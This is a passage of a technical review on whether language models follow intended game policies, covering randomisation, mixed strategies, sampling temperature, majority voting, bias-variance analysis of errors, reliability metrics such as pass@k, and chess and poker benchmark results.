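If a model can't produce randomness, it can be given a random number to use. Gu and colleagues included a random number u between 0 and 1 with the request, and the models used ordinary arithmetic to convert it into a choice. To choose among seven colours, Qwen3-32B divided the range into seven equal parts and picked purple, the fifth colour, because u was 0.639. For unequal probabilities of 0.2 left, 0.4 right, 0.3 up and 0.1 down, it assigned numbers below 0.2 to left, those from 0.2 to 0.6 to right, and so on, so a u of 0.337 meant right.

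Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the chi-square test on the digits this way, all with the same p-value of 0.23. The results were probably identical because the models converted the same random numbers without error, so the test was measuring the numbers they had received. Only models with at least 8 billion parameters passed on the bell curve, which requires harder arithmetic. Any of the passing models could presumably use the method for a patrol, inspecting A when u is below 0.25, B when it is between 0.25 and 0.5, and so on.

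In the next experiment, the models received a seed and the code of a simple random number generator but could not run the code. The generator multiplies the seed by 1,103,515,245, adds 12,345, keeps the remainder after division by 2³¹, and takes the last digit. From a seed of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly calculated the remainder as 1,856,145,921 and answered 1. Gemini matched the generator's digit 94.3% of the time, and Qwen3-8B 97.5%. For samples from a bell curve, which need a second pass through the generator, Gemini's accuracy dropped below 5% because it had to multiply two very large numbers.

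The method still depends on well-chosen seeds. When models made up their own, they favoured certain seeds and the bias returned. Gu and colleagues suggest using the request number plus a constant, but with this generator an even seed always gives an odd digit and vice versa. The digits would therefore alternate between odd and even, and an opponent who knew the method could rule out half the possible digits each time, even though the overall frequencies would look excellent.

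Letting the models write and run Python code should avoid the arithmetic, but at first the results were still heavily biased, even though the models called the standard random function. Gu and colleagues suspect that the code's environment started from the same seed each time. Adding an instruction to seed the generator from the current time fixed the problem for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The two Gemini 2.5 models did not always follow the instruction, and requests sent at nearly the same moment could still get related results. Gu and colleagues recommend a sampler outside the model that keeps its own state between requests.

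*String Seed of Thought* (2025) argues that the randomness need not come from outside the model. Its prompt tells the model to write a random-looking string and then compute its choice from the characters. The researchers tested this in 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs. The programs could see both players' full move history but the model could not, so its only defence was to be unpredictable. They report that the method made its moves unpredictable.

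This is consistent with the finding about self-made seeds, because a long string can be much more random than any one choice within it. Suppose each character has a value whose remainder after division by 3 is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the model draws ten such characters independently and adds their values, the remainder of the total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities within 0.001 of one third. The method relies on token sampling to vary the string, since a model that kept writing the same string would also keep making the same choice.

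### Deciding to randomise

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) separates recognising the need to randomise from producing randomness. Its game is based on the Chinese story of Tian Ji, who won a series of horse races by changing the order in which his horses ran. If two players have identical sets of seven horses, a player who knows the other's order can race their weakest horse against the other's strongest and win the remaining six races. Any fixed order can therefore be exploited, and in equilibrium players pick an order completely at random. The program offered randomly generated options, so a model only had to select one of them to randomise.

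Prompts could steer the stronger of the five models tested towards random play, especially a prompt stating that uniform random play is the equilibrium. The study concludes that the ability is "neither consistent nor robust". A model that randomises only after the prompt states the equilibrium is following an instruction, which is useful for obeying an intended policy but doesn't show that the model can find one.

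Models can also get the probabilities wrong. In *matching pennies*, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. In an asymmetric version, the matching player might win 9 points for two heads and 1 for two tails, while the other player wins 1 point for any mismatch. The matching player's equilibrium is still 50–50, despite the temptation to favour heads, because the opponent can respond to any bias towards heads by always playing tails. The larger prize changes the opponent's equilibrium, to 10% heads.

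*Do Language Models Mix?* found that models without a randomising tool almost always played the same action, and which one depended on their own prize and on the order of the options. When told what probabilities to use, the models usually chose the action with the higher probability. Reasoning did not correct either failure. With a tool that drew at random, every model followed prescribed probabilities closely, but models did not always play the equilibrium when they had to choose the probabilities themselves.

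*Failure to Mix* (2025) assesses the models' reasoning more favourably, reporting cases in which they derived the correct mixed strategy but failed to execute it, as in the server patrol. Models therefore seem to recognise the need for randomness fairly reliably when the prompt states the probabilities, but less reliably when the payoffs make one option more tempting or the prompt doesn't state that need. Their failure to execute the policy without outside help is the more consistent finding.

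### Algorithms that build the mixture

Kempinski and colleagues had a program construct the mixed policy from many suggestions by Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. Most of their reported results come from Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. The larger force wins each field, and the player who wins more fields wins the game. Their version has 45 possible allocations.

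As a baseline, Kempinski and colleagues asked the model for an allocation many times and treated the frequencies as its mixed policy. Unlike the Gemini models on patrol, it used all 45 options, at roughly equal rates. But it chose bad options more often, and its two most frequent allocations each left two fields empty, which makes winning impossible. The baseline was not good, but it was hard to exploit, which they attribute to the breadth of its choices and not to strategy.

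The three algorithms improve the policy in rounds. In each round, the program gives the model the opponent's likely play and prompts it for a reply.

- **BRIRLM** draws the opponent's allocations from the previous round's policy. It collects the model's replies, plays them against further draws in many simulated contests, and gives each reply a probability equal to the share of contests in which it scored best.
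- **FPIRLM** works in the same way but draws the opponent's allocations from all earlier rounds.
- **PSROLM** keeps a growing list of allocations. It calculates the equilibrium of the game restricted to that list, asks the model for replies to it, adds the most common reply to the list, and calculates the equilibrium again.

The exploitability of the resulting policies varied widely. (The scale differs between games, so only figures in the same row are comparable.)

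| Game | BRIRLM | FPIRLM | PSROLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Tennis Coach (ordering four players against a rival team) | 1 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| All-pay auction (every bidder pays) | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.059 |

BRIRLM did badly because it is trained only to beat its last policy. In Colonel Blotto it cycled through three policies, like a player who always counters the previous throw and so moves from rock to paper to scissors. Its peak results against the baseline were the highest, but it was also the easiest to exploit, with an exploitability of 1, which in this game means that an informed opponent wins every time. FPIRLM avoids the cycle by taking earlier rounds into account.

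Kempinski and colleagues also prove that a simplified PSROLM eventually reaches the equilibrium if the model has some chance of suggesting every possible action. The list keeps growing until it contains the whole game, which the program then solves exactly. Suggestions chosen uniformly at random would satisfy the same condition, so the theorem doesn't depend on the model understanding the game. With only 45 allocations, the program could have started with the full list and not used the model.

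## Would removing randomness make the model follow its policy?

If random draws cause a model's departures from its policy, the departures should stop once the model always plays its most probable move. Departures with other causes can remain. A model can misread a board the same way on every run, and Gemma 2 passed over the untried buttons even at temperature zero. A mixed policy requires randomness, so removing it makes a departure certain. Batch-invariant kernels and similar tools make a model's play repeatable, but whether that helps depends on which move the model makes most probable in each position.

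### Splitting departures into bias and variance

*Bias* is a tendency to make the same wrong move every time, and *variance* is the spread of moves across runs. Statisticians first defined both for numerical predictions, which can be averaged, unlike moves. *A unifying approach on bias and variance analysis for classification* (2021) describes several competing definitions for discrete choices, some with odd properties such as negative variance.

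One version suits games well. (It appears in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Survival Analysis Problems* (2011), which prints the factor of one half twice.) Let p(a) be the share of runs in which the model plays a, and let a* be the one move that the policy allows. Then

$$1 - p(a^*) = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big(\mathbf{1}[a = a^*] - p(a)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \sum_a p(a)^2\Big)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

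The left side is how often the model departs from the policy. The symbol **1**[a = a*] is 1 for the intended move and 0 for any other, so the bias term measures how far the model's move frequencies are from the policy. The variance term is half the chance that two runs produce different moves.

The statistician Gareth James proposed another split, which measures the effect of randomness more directly. The *systematic effect* is the departure rate the model would have if it always played its most common move. The *variance effect* is how much randomness raises or lowers that rate.

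### A model that is right in one position and wrong in another

Suppose a model plays the intended move with probability 0.8 in one position and 0.4 in another, and a single wrong move has the remaining probability in each. Suppose also that each move is one token, so temperature zero always selects the most probable move.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1: intended move | 80% | 40% | 60% |
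| Departures due to bias | 4% | 36% | 20% |
| Departures due to variance | 16% | 24% | 20% |
| Temperature 0: intended move | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Departures due to bias | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Departures due to variance | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature zero, the model's moves no longer vary, but it departs from the policy more often than before. It follows the policy every time in position 1 and never in position 2, so it is wrong half the time. On James's split, randomness lowers the rate at which the model follows the policy by 20 percentage points in position 1 and raises it by 40 in position 2.

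Temperature zero therefore beats sampling only if the share of positions where the model favours the intended move is higher than its average probability of playing that move. Here the two figures are 50% and 60%, so sampling does better. An intermediate temperature of 0.5 does slightly better than either. The model then plays the intended move 94% of the time in position 1 and 31% in position 2, or about 62% on average.

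Studies of games have found that raising the temperature can make moves better or worse. *Show, Don't Tell* (2024), which tested GPT models on simple games, reports that incorrect moves became more common with temperature in noughts and crosses but less common in Connect Four. *Transcendence* (2024) shows chess positions in which lowering the temperature led a model to the correct move. In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024), a small chess model that had to produce a legal move found more checks and checkmates as the temperature rose, up to a plateau at 3.5. All three studies used models that are now old, and they measured the quality of moves, not whether the model followed an instruction. The pattern would be expected if the most probable moves are mostly right in some models and mostly wrong in others.

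The all-or-nothing pattern has also appeared outside games. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) set the temperature to zero for Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. Centaur became more repetitive. Its average learning performance was still close to people's, but its scores now formed two clusters.

### Majority voting

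Instead of lowering the temperature, a harness can sample several replies for the same position and play the most common move. Voting has the following effect in the two example positions.

| Replies in the vote | Intended move, position 1 | Intended move, position 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% | 63% |
| 25 | Over 99.9% | 15% | 58% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

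A small vote helps a little here, because it improves play in position 1 more than it worsens play in position 2. A large vote makes the error in position 2 more likely, and with enough replies the result is the same as at temperature zero. The intended move can win with less than half of the votes. If it has probability 0.4 and three wrong moves have 0.2 each, a large vote almost always selects it, even though most single replies are wrong.

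Voting also removes errors that a rule-checking harness doesn't detect. In the first noughts-and-crosses position, a vote of five replies would raise how often the model blocks from 90% to at least 99%, whereas retrying after invalid replies raised it only to 94%.

For a reasoning model, voting and temperature zero can give different moves. At temperature zero, the model follows a single chain of reasoning, which may end in a move that few other chains reach. Voting estimates the move that the chains reach most often, but it requires running the model several times per turn.

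Taking the majority of several draws and setting the temperature to zero both distort a mixed policy. Suppose the intended policy in a poker position is to bet 60% of the time and check 40%, and the model's draws match it perfectly. Taking the majority of 25 draws would make the model check only 15% of the time, and at temperature zero it would never check. This policy requires variation, which would be an error only if the policy prescribed a single move. Raising the temperature doesn't reliably help either, since *Do Language Models Mix?* found that it moved the frequency of each choice towards one half whatever the equilibrium.

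### How much of a model's error is variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured bias and variance in several kinds of task, though not in games. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge. They also asked models to make 500 software repairs and to answer questions about matters such as being disconnected. Each model answered each item at least 30 times. For the repairs, they recorded which of the program's tests each attempt passed, so a model that failed the same two tests on every attempt had bias but no variance.

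They define *error-incoherence* as the share of total error that is variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i},$$

where i runs over the questions. It is 0 if a model makes the same errors every time and 1 if all its errors are inconsistent. In the two-position example it is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, at temperature 1.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every kind of task. Harder questions produce longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also split each question's answers at their median length. The longer answers had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. Model size had no consistent effect. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, but the second trend was noisy.

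Hägele and colleagues then collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of E. This divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. They warn that averaging may be impractical where actions are irreversible. This isn't a problem in most games, because a harness can collect several proposed moves before it plays one.

However, not all of the variance comes from random draws. In the multiple-choice tests, the 30 answers came from ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three answers for each set, so some of the variance came from changes in the prompt and would remain at temperature zero. Another experiment used small models trained to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. These models ran at temperature zero, and all the measured variance came from differences between the 4,096 starting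 points. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance.

### Objections to the measure

The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the ratio ignores how often a model errs. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost never wrong, yet nearly all of its error counts as incoherent. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. In replies, members of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had confused readers, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They defended the ratio as a measure of the kind of errors a model makes, separate from their number. That defense is fair, but anyone deciding whether to switch off sampling also needs to know how many errors the model makes.

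*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) raises a more technical problem with the formula Hägele and colleagues used for their main results. Unlike the formula above, it is based on logarithms and takes the geometric mean of a model's samples as its central answer. When each sample is a single choice, that mean puts almost all its weight on the most common answer. If that answer is right, the formula therefore counts every error on the question as variance. The result is roughly the number of samples that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number that are wrong. For the two-position example, that gives (0.2 + 0.4)/(0.2 + 0.6), or 0.75, instead of 0.5.

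The size of the variance share therefore depends heavily on the formula. The trends may depend on it less, since Hägele and colleagues report similar trends with the other formula. The problem is also less severe in their main multiple-choice results, where the commercial models gave a probability for each answer instead of a single choice.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, raises a third criticism, that variance has several possible causes. The model may have lost track of an instruction it read much earlier, failed to look for information it needed, or weighed conflicting aims badly. The post proposes repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision to see whether the errors disappear. It predicts that most of them would disappear, but reports no test.

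In games, a false belief can also vary between runs. For example, a model may misplace a knight in three runs out of ten. Its moves then vary, but a false belief still explains the errors. Setting the temperature to zero would make the model place the knight on the same square each time, but that square might be wrong. Showing the model the board again could correct the error in every run.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

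Researchers who test *agents*, models that carry out tasks over many steps, increasingly run each task several times. They report two measures with confusingly similar names. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

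*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time. Over three attempts, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, but only a 34.3% chance of succeeding all three times.

When p comes from a small number of runs, putting the observed success rate into these formulas gives biased estimates. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k from C successes in N runs:

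$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

The pass@k estimate is the share of all groups of k runs that contain at least one success. The pass^k estimate is the share in which every run succeeds. With seven successes in ten runs, the estimates are 99.2% for pass@3 and 29.2% for pass^3.

An average success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that fails at random from one that always fails the same tasks. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task has a pass^3 (the chance of succeeding on all three runs) of 34.3%. An agent that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^3 of 70%, and its pass@3 (the chance of succeeding at least once in three runs) is also 70%. Only the first agent has randomness to remove. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates the two cases by sorting tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and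 on none.

Current agents succeed inconsistently on some tasks and fail every time on others. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores were two to three times lower when all three attempts had to succeed than when one success was enough. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis in several stages, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54.2% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3), but only 31.2% in all three (pass^3). It failed all three attempts at every task in another group of 18, so repeating or voting on its answers would not have helped. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran 500 tasks ten times each, criticizes many studies for still reporting one success rate, often from a single run.

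These measures can also make temperature zero look better than it is. In the two-position example, the average pass^3 is 28.8% with sampling and 50% at temperature zero, even though the model plays the intended move less often at temperature zero. In a game that passes through both positions, the model plays the intended move in both 32% of the time with sampling (0.8 × 0.4) and never at temperature zero.

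### Replaying fixed positions

The harness could determine whether removing randomness makes a particular agent follow its policy by replaying a fixed set of positions many times, as suggested earlier, both with the agent's normal sampling and with sampling off. The test designer writes down in advance which moves the intended policy allows in each position, and the harness records every move, including illegal ones.

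If the agent plays the intended move most often with sampling on and always plays it with sampling off, randomness was causing the departures in that position. If it plays a wrong move most often, turning sampling off will make it repeat that move every time, and randomness isn't the cause of the error. For a mixed policy, the test compares how often the agent plays each move with the intended probabilities, which only the runs with sampling on can match. For commercial models that ignore the temperature setting, sampling the same position many times can at least identify the most common move.

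The test needs many runs per position. In position 2 of the example, the intended move would appear at least as often as the wrong one in about 18% of tests with 30 runs and about 3% of tests with 100 runs. Hägele and colleagues similarly found that 30 samples gave stable totals over a whole set of questions, but not necessarily stable results for each question.

Published data cover parts of this test. Gu and colleagues' server patrol replays one position with sampling on and scores the model's choices against an explicit mixed policy. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) replays positions and scores the model's moves with a search program, which measures their strength but not whether they follow an instruction.

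The closest match is *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026), which scored every decision of three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters in five small games with hidden information, mostly by comparing it with an equilibrium policy. At temperature zero, the model's action never changed with the state in 16 of the 46 assessable combinations of model, game and opponent, compared with 5 of 50 at temperature 0.2. For example, OLMo 2's action in Kuhn poker did not depend on its card at temperature zero, but it did at 0.2.

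Part of that drop may be an artefact, because a single stray draw can stop an action from counting as constant. The results at temperature zero also depended on the prompt. With an earlier version of the prompts, OLMo's action in Kuhn poker mostly varied with the state, while Mistral's never did. The later version reversed this pattern.

Other errors barely depended on temperature. Kingston and colleagues also asked the models for the probabilities of the opponent's hidden cards or other private information. The average total variation distance between their answers and the correct equilibrium probabilities was 0.25 to 0.29 at temperature zero and 0.25 to 0.30 at temperature 0.2. Random draws are unlikely to explain those errors. The study included no reasoning models, tested only low-temperature sampling, and used the positions that came up in play instead of a fixed set.

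## Do stronger models and longer reasoning stop the departures?

The models that Kingston and colleagues tested were small and did not reason at length before answering, so their errors might disappear in better models. Illegal moves largely have. The best chess player among the models of early 2026 almost never needed a second attempt at a move, while the previous generation still lost games through illegal moves. It is much less clear whether stronger models also follow a stated policy more closely, because most published results record only whether the moves were legal and who won.

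### Chess against a random opponent

*LLM CHESS* tries to separate following instructions from playing well by giving the model an opponent that picks its moves at random. On each turn the model can request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. The program starts a new conversation every turn and doesn't show the earlier moves. A model forfeits the game if it makes three attempts without a valid reply, or uses ten exchanges without making a move. The game is a draw if it reaches 100 moves.

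Each model played 30 games as Black. The games ended as follows, on average.

| Outcome | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Model forfeited | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Random player gave checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Model gave checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |

These averages cover only the 44 models that scored above zero. The other 35 forfeited every game. Across all 79, about three games in four ended in a forfeit. Any of these models could have avoided illegal moves by requesting the list of legal moves and copying one, but many of the failures were replies that the program could not read.

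The reasoning models in the table also tend to be newer, so reasoning alone may not explain the gap between the two columns. A fairer comparison uses the same model, or a closely related one, with more and less reasoning. The fuller results, which include extra games for some models, allow three such comparisons.

| Comparison | Forfeits with less reasoning | Forfeits with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
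| o3-mini, low and medium effort | 16 of 56 games | 1 of 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with thinking | 5 of 42 | 0 of 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it | 67 of 70 | 18 of 31 |

Forfeits fell in all three cases, which is fairly good evidence that reasoning helps. In *AutoHarness*, a newer model, GPT-5.2, also did better with reasoning. Its average reward across 16 single-player games was 0.635 without thinking and 0.844 with high thinking, though that reward depends on skill as well as legal play.

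Long reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid play. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote an average of 8,158 tokens per move, more than any other model with a published figure, and forfeited all 30 of its games. Qwen2.5-Max wrote about 6 tokens per move, barely enough for the move itself, and never forfeited in 60 games. But it did not play well against an opponent that moved at random, losing two games and drawing the other 58 because it reached the move limit without checkmate.

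Some reasoning models evidently found good moves but failed to submit them properly, a fairly literal knowing-doing gap that more reasoning would not obviously close. The researchers took proposals from DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini and had a non-reasoning model from the GPT-4.1 family write the final reply. Every game ran to its natural end, compared with 62.4% of games for DeepSeek-R1 alone, and the score, which counts a draw as half a win, rose from 32.3% to 62.9%. The same arrangement raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41.9% to 78.9%. GPT-4.1 mini never beat the random player by itself, so the better moves presumably came from the reasoning models.

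### The same game in a different prompt

The researchers also changed the prompt for two reasoning models, both set to low effort, and played 30 games in each version.

| Version of the prompt | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with three actions | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board always shown | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Legal moves always shown | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Both shown, so the only action is to move | 71.7% | 96.7% |
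| Board in one-line notation | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| One-line notation, no legal moves available | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Earlier moves shown | 75.0% | 76.7% |

Neither model forfeited a game with the standard prompt, so the rise in o4-mini's score from 73.3% to 96.7% with the simpler prompt can't come from fewer invalid replies. It came from turning draws into wins. Because the prompt can change the policy, a measurement of how closely a model follows an instruction in one harness may not hold in another. Small differences in the table mean little, since a score from 30 such games has a standard error of about 4 or 5 points.

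Taking away the legal moves hurt both models. For this test, the researchers had to replace the ordinary board diagram with one-line notation because the diagram doesn't show castling rights, so the proper baseline is one-line notation with the legal moves included. Against that baseline, o4-mini lost about 8 points and Grok 3 Mini about 27. The paper's main text describes o4-mini's change as an improvement because it compares the result with the standard prompt, but the appendix uses the right baseline. Grok 3 Mini scored 36.7%, so it lost more games than it won. The random player never checkmated a reasoning model in the main test, so most of these losses were probably forfeits.

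### Fewer retries, and most of them late

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested models available in February 2026 with a chess harness that never supplies the legal moves. Each pair of models played 40 games, and the appendix counts the retries that followed illegal or badly formatted moves.

| Model | Chess rating (lowest set to 0) | Retries per game |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | Under 0.2 |
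| o3 | 1009 | About 0.5 to 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | Usually well under 1 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | About 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | About 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | Over 5, often over 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | Over 5, often over 10 |

(A figure caption gives these rates per turn, but the harness allows only three retries in a turn, so an average above five must be per game.)

Stronger players generally needed fewer retries, but GPT-5.2 needed fewer than o3 despite its lower rating. Gemini 3 Pro's figure means that it typically played five or more whole games between retries, without ever seeing a list of legal moves.

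In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half of the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised standard openings and became less reliable as positions grew more complex. The retries still clustered in the middle and late stages when the researchers started games from 20 different popular openings, so familiarity with one opening can't fully explain the pattern.

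Losing may cause some of the illegal moves. The researchers often saw a model in check propose a move that left its king attacked. A player in a bad position is in check more often and has fewer legal moves, so a weak model more often reaches positions where legal moves are harder to find. A model's retry rate also varied considerably with its opponent. These rates therefore depend on the positions a model reached as well as on its ability to follow the rules, and testing every model on the same fixed positions would separate the two effects.

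### How often a model has to err to forfeit a game

If a single illegal move ended the game, a model whose moves are legal 99% of the time would forfeit about a third of its 40-move games, by the arithmetic given earlier. Retries change this completely, provided the attempts are independent. If each attempt is illegal with probability q, the model fails all four attempts at a move with probability q⁴, and its chance of forfeiting within 40 moves is

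$$1 - (1 - q^4)^{40}.$$

If the model proposes illegal moves on 1% of its attempts (q = 1%), its chance of forfeiting is about 4 in ten million. That chance reaches 50% when q is about 36%.

Retry counts give a rough estimate of q for weak models. On the same assumption, the expected number of retries per turn is q + q² + q³. A model that needs 10 retries in a 40-turn game averages 0.25 per turn, so its q is about 20% and it would forfeit only about 6% of its games.

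*AutoHarness* reports that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a 2025 Kaggle chess contest came from illegal moves. If that contest also allowed four attempts per move, and errors were independent, a very large share of attempts would have to be illegal to produce many forfeits. It seems more likely that after one illegal attempt, the next is likely to be illegal too. If a model has a bishop on the wrong square, a message saying only that its move was invalid doesn't correct the bishop's position.

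A model that rarely makes an illegal first attempt can still forfeit often if it repeats its errors. Suppose its first attempt at a move is illegal only 5% of the time, but after each illegal attempt the next one is also illegal 70% of the time. The chance of forfeiting at any one move is then 0.05 × 0.7³, or about 1.7%, and the chance over 40 moves is about 50%. The model with independent errors on 36% of its attempts forfeits about as often. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report only the retry totals, but the full game records they released could be used to count how often a second attempt fails after the first.

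The share of losses caused by illegal moves is also a poor guide to whether models are improving. *ChessArena* counts losses by forfeit and by checkmate for several reasoning models.

| Model | Losses by forfeit, without a list of legal moves | Losses by forfeit, with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 12 | 0 of 2 |
| o3 | 6 of 13 | Not given |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 9 of 17 | 0 of 7 |

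Forfeits make up 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's losses here, compared with 78% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash in the Kaggle contest. This doesn't mean that Pro broke the rules more often, because as a model gets better at avoiding checkmate, forfeits become a larger share of its losses even if their number stays the same. A model that lost only one game in a thousand, by an illegal move, would have a share of 100%. Illegal attempts per move would be a better measure of how often a model breaks the rules.

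The table also shows that reasoning models still had this problem recently. Without the list, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lost games lasted only 16 moves on average. Gemini 3 Pro's record in Game Arena comes from a different harness, but the change of harness probably doesn't explain such a large improvement.

### When earlier mistakes make later ones more likely

Errors may also depend on one another across turns. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no strategy. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. On every turn the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt supplied both the facts and the plan, so the task tested only whether the model carried out the plan.

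The instruction determines one correct answer in every state, so it works as an intended policy in the strict sense, even though the task is not a game. The task is closer to a test of policy-following than most game benchmarks are.

If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate of s is

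$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At a per-step accuracy (p) of 99%, a model has a 50% chance (s) of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the model complete a task about ten times as long, so a small gain in accuracy per move can matter a great deal in a long game.

The models did worse than this formula predicts because their accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 it had more than a 50% chance of having made at least one mistake. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline was not just old errors carrying forward.

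To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*, and larger model size did not remove it. They suggest that a model trained to continue text is likely to follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake.

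Reasoning did remove this effect, at least in the Qwen3 family. With thinking switched on, the models' accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern, or that the models may be less influenced by earlier turns because the program removes their previous reasoning from the conversation. Prompting other models to reason step by step or check their answers did not have the same benefit, although deleting the earlier history did help.

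Reasoning also let models complete longer sums in one reply. The researchers measured the longest sum each model could complete with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, while the largest models that answered without reasoning could not get past six. These are all 2025 models, so current ones may well do better.

It isn't clear how much self-conditioning affects games. A chess harness rejects illegal moves, so the model doesn't see them in the move list on later turns, but it does see its bad legal moves. In *LLM CHESS*, however, showing the earlier moves improved play. Blunders (moves that cut the estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points) fell from 9.1% of Grok 3 Mini's moves to 3.5%, and from 11.2% of o4-mini's to 1.6%. Both are reasoning models, so this fits the result for Qwen3. The same test would be more informative on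 models that don't reason, since they would be expected to copy their mistakes.

### Winning at poker and following the instruction

The poker matches in Game Arena bear more directly on whether moves follow an intended policy, because the models are instructed to play an equilibrium strategy and deviate only to exploit the opponent. Each pair of models played 20,000 hands, with every deal played twice so that both models held the same cards.

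At the start of a two-player hand, one player puts in a small forced bet and the other a larger one, called the *big blind*. The player with the small bet acts first. If that player raises, the other can call, raise again, or fold and lose the big blind. Here is how six of the ten models responded to such a raise, along with their average winnings over all hands.

| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Folded | Called | Raised again |
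|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 7.6% | 57.0% | 35.4% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 21.9% | 43.8% | 34.3% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 12.5% | 30.8% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 14.4% | 69.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | 43.8% | 50.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 20.8% | 61.0% | 18.3% |

GPT-5.2 won the most and beat every opponent, but this doesn't show that it followed the instruction. An equilibrium policy in poker doesn't lose on average, and it wins something from opponents who make outright mistakes, though not as much as possible. GPT-5.2 could have won by playing an equilibrium policy against poor opponents, by exploiting their particular mistakes, or by playing aggressively in a way that didn't follow the instruction but happened to work against them.

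Heavy losses are more informative because the two players swap seats and cards, so an equilibrium player should not lose on average to anyone. GPT-5 mini lost about 95 big blinds per 100 hands (95% confidence interval 87 to 103), so it was not playing near an equilibrium. It might still have been trying to follow the instruction by exploiting its opponents, but doing it badly.

A player should fold less often against small raises, so GPT-5.2's fold rate of 7.59%, the lowest of the ten, is less direct evidence about its policy than it looks. The big blind in these games was 2 chips. If the opponent raises to 6, calling costs 4 chips and makes a pot of 12, so, ignoring later bets, a call breaks even when the player wins a third of the time. If the opponent raises only to 4, calling costs 2 chips and makes a pot of 8, so the player needs to win only a quarter of the time.

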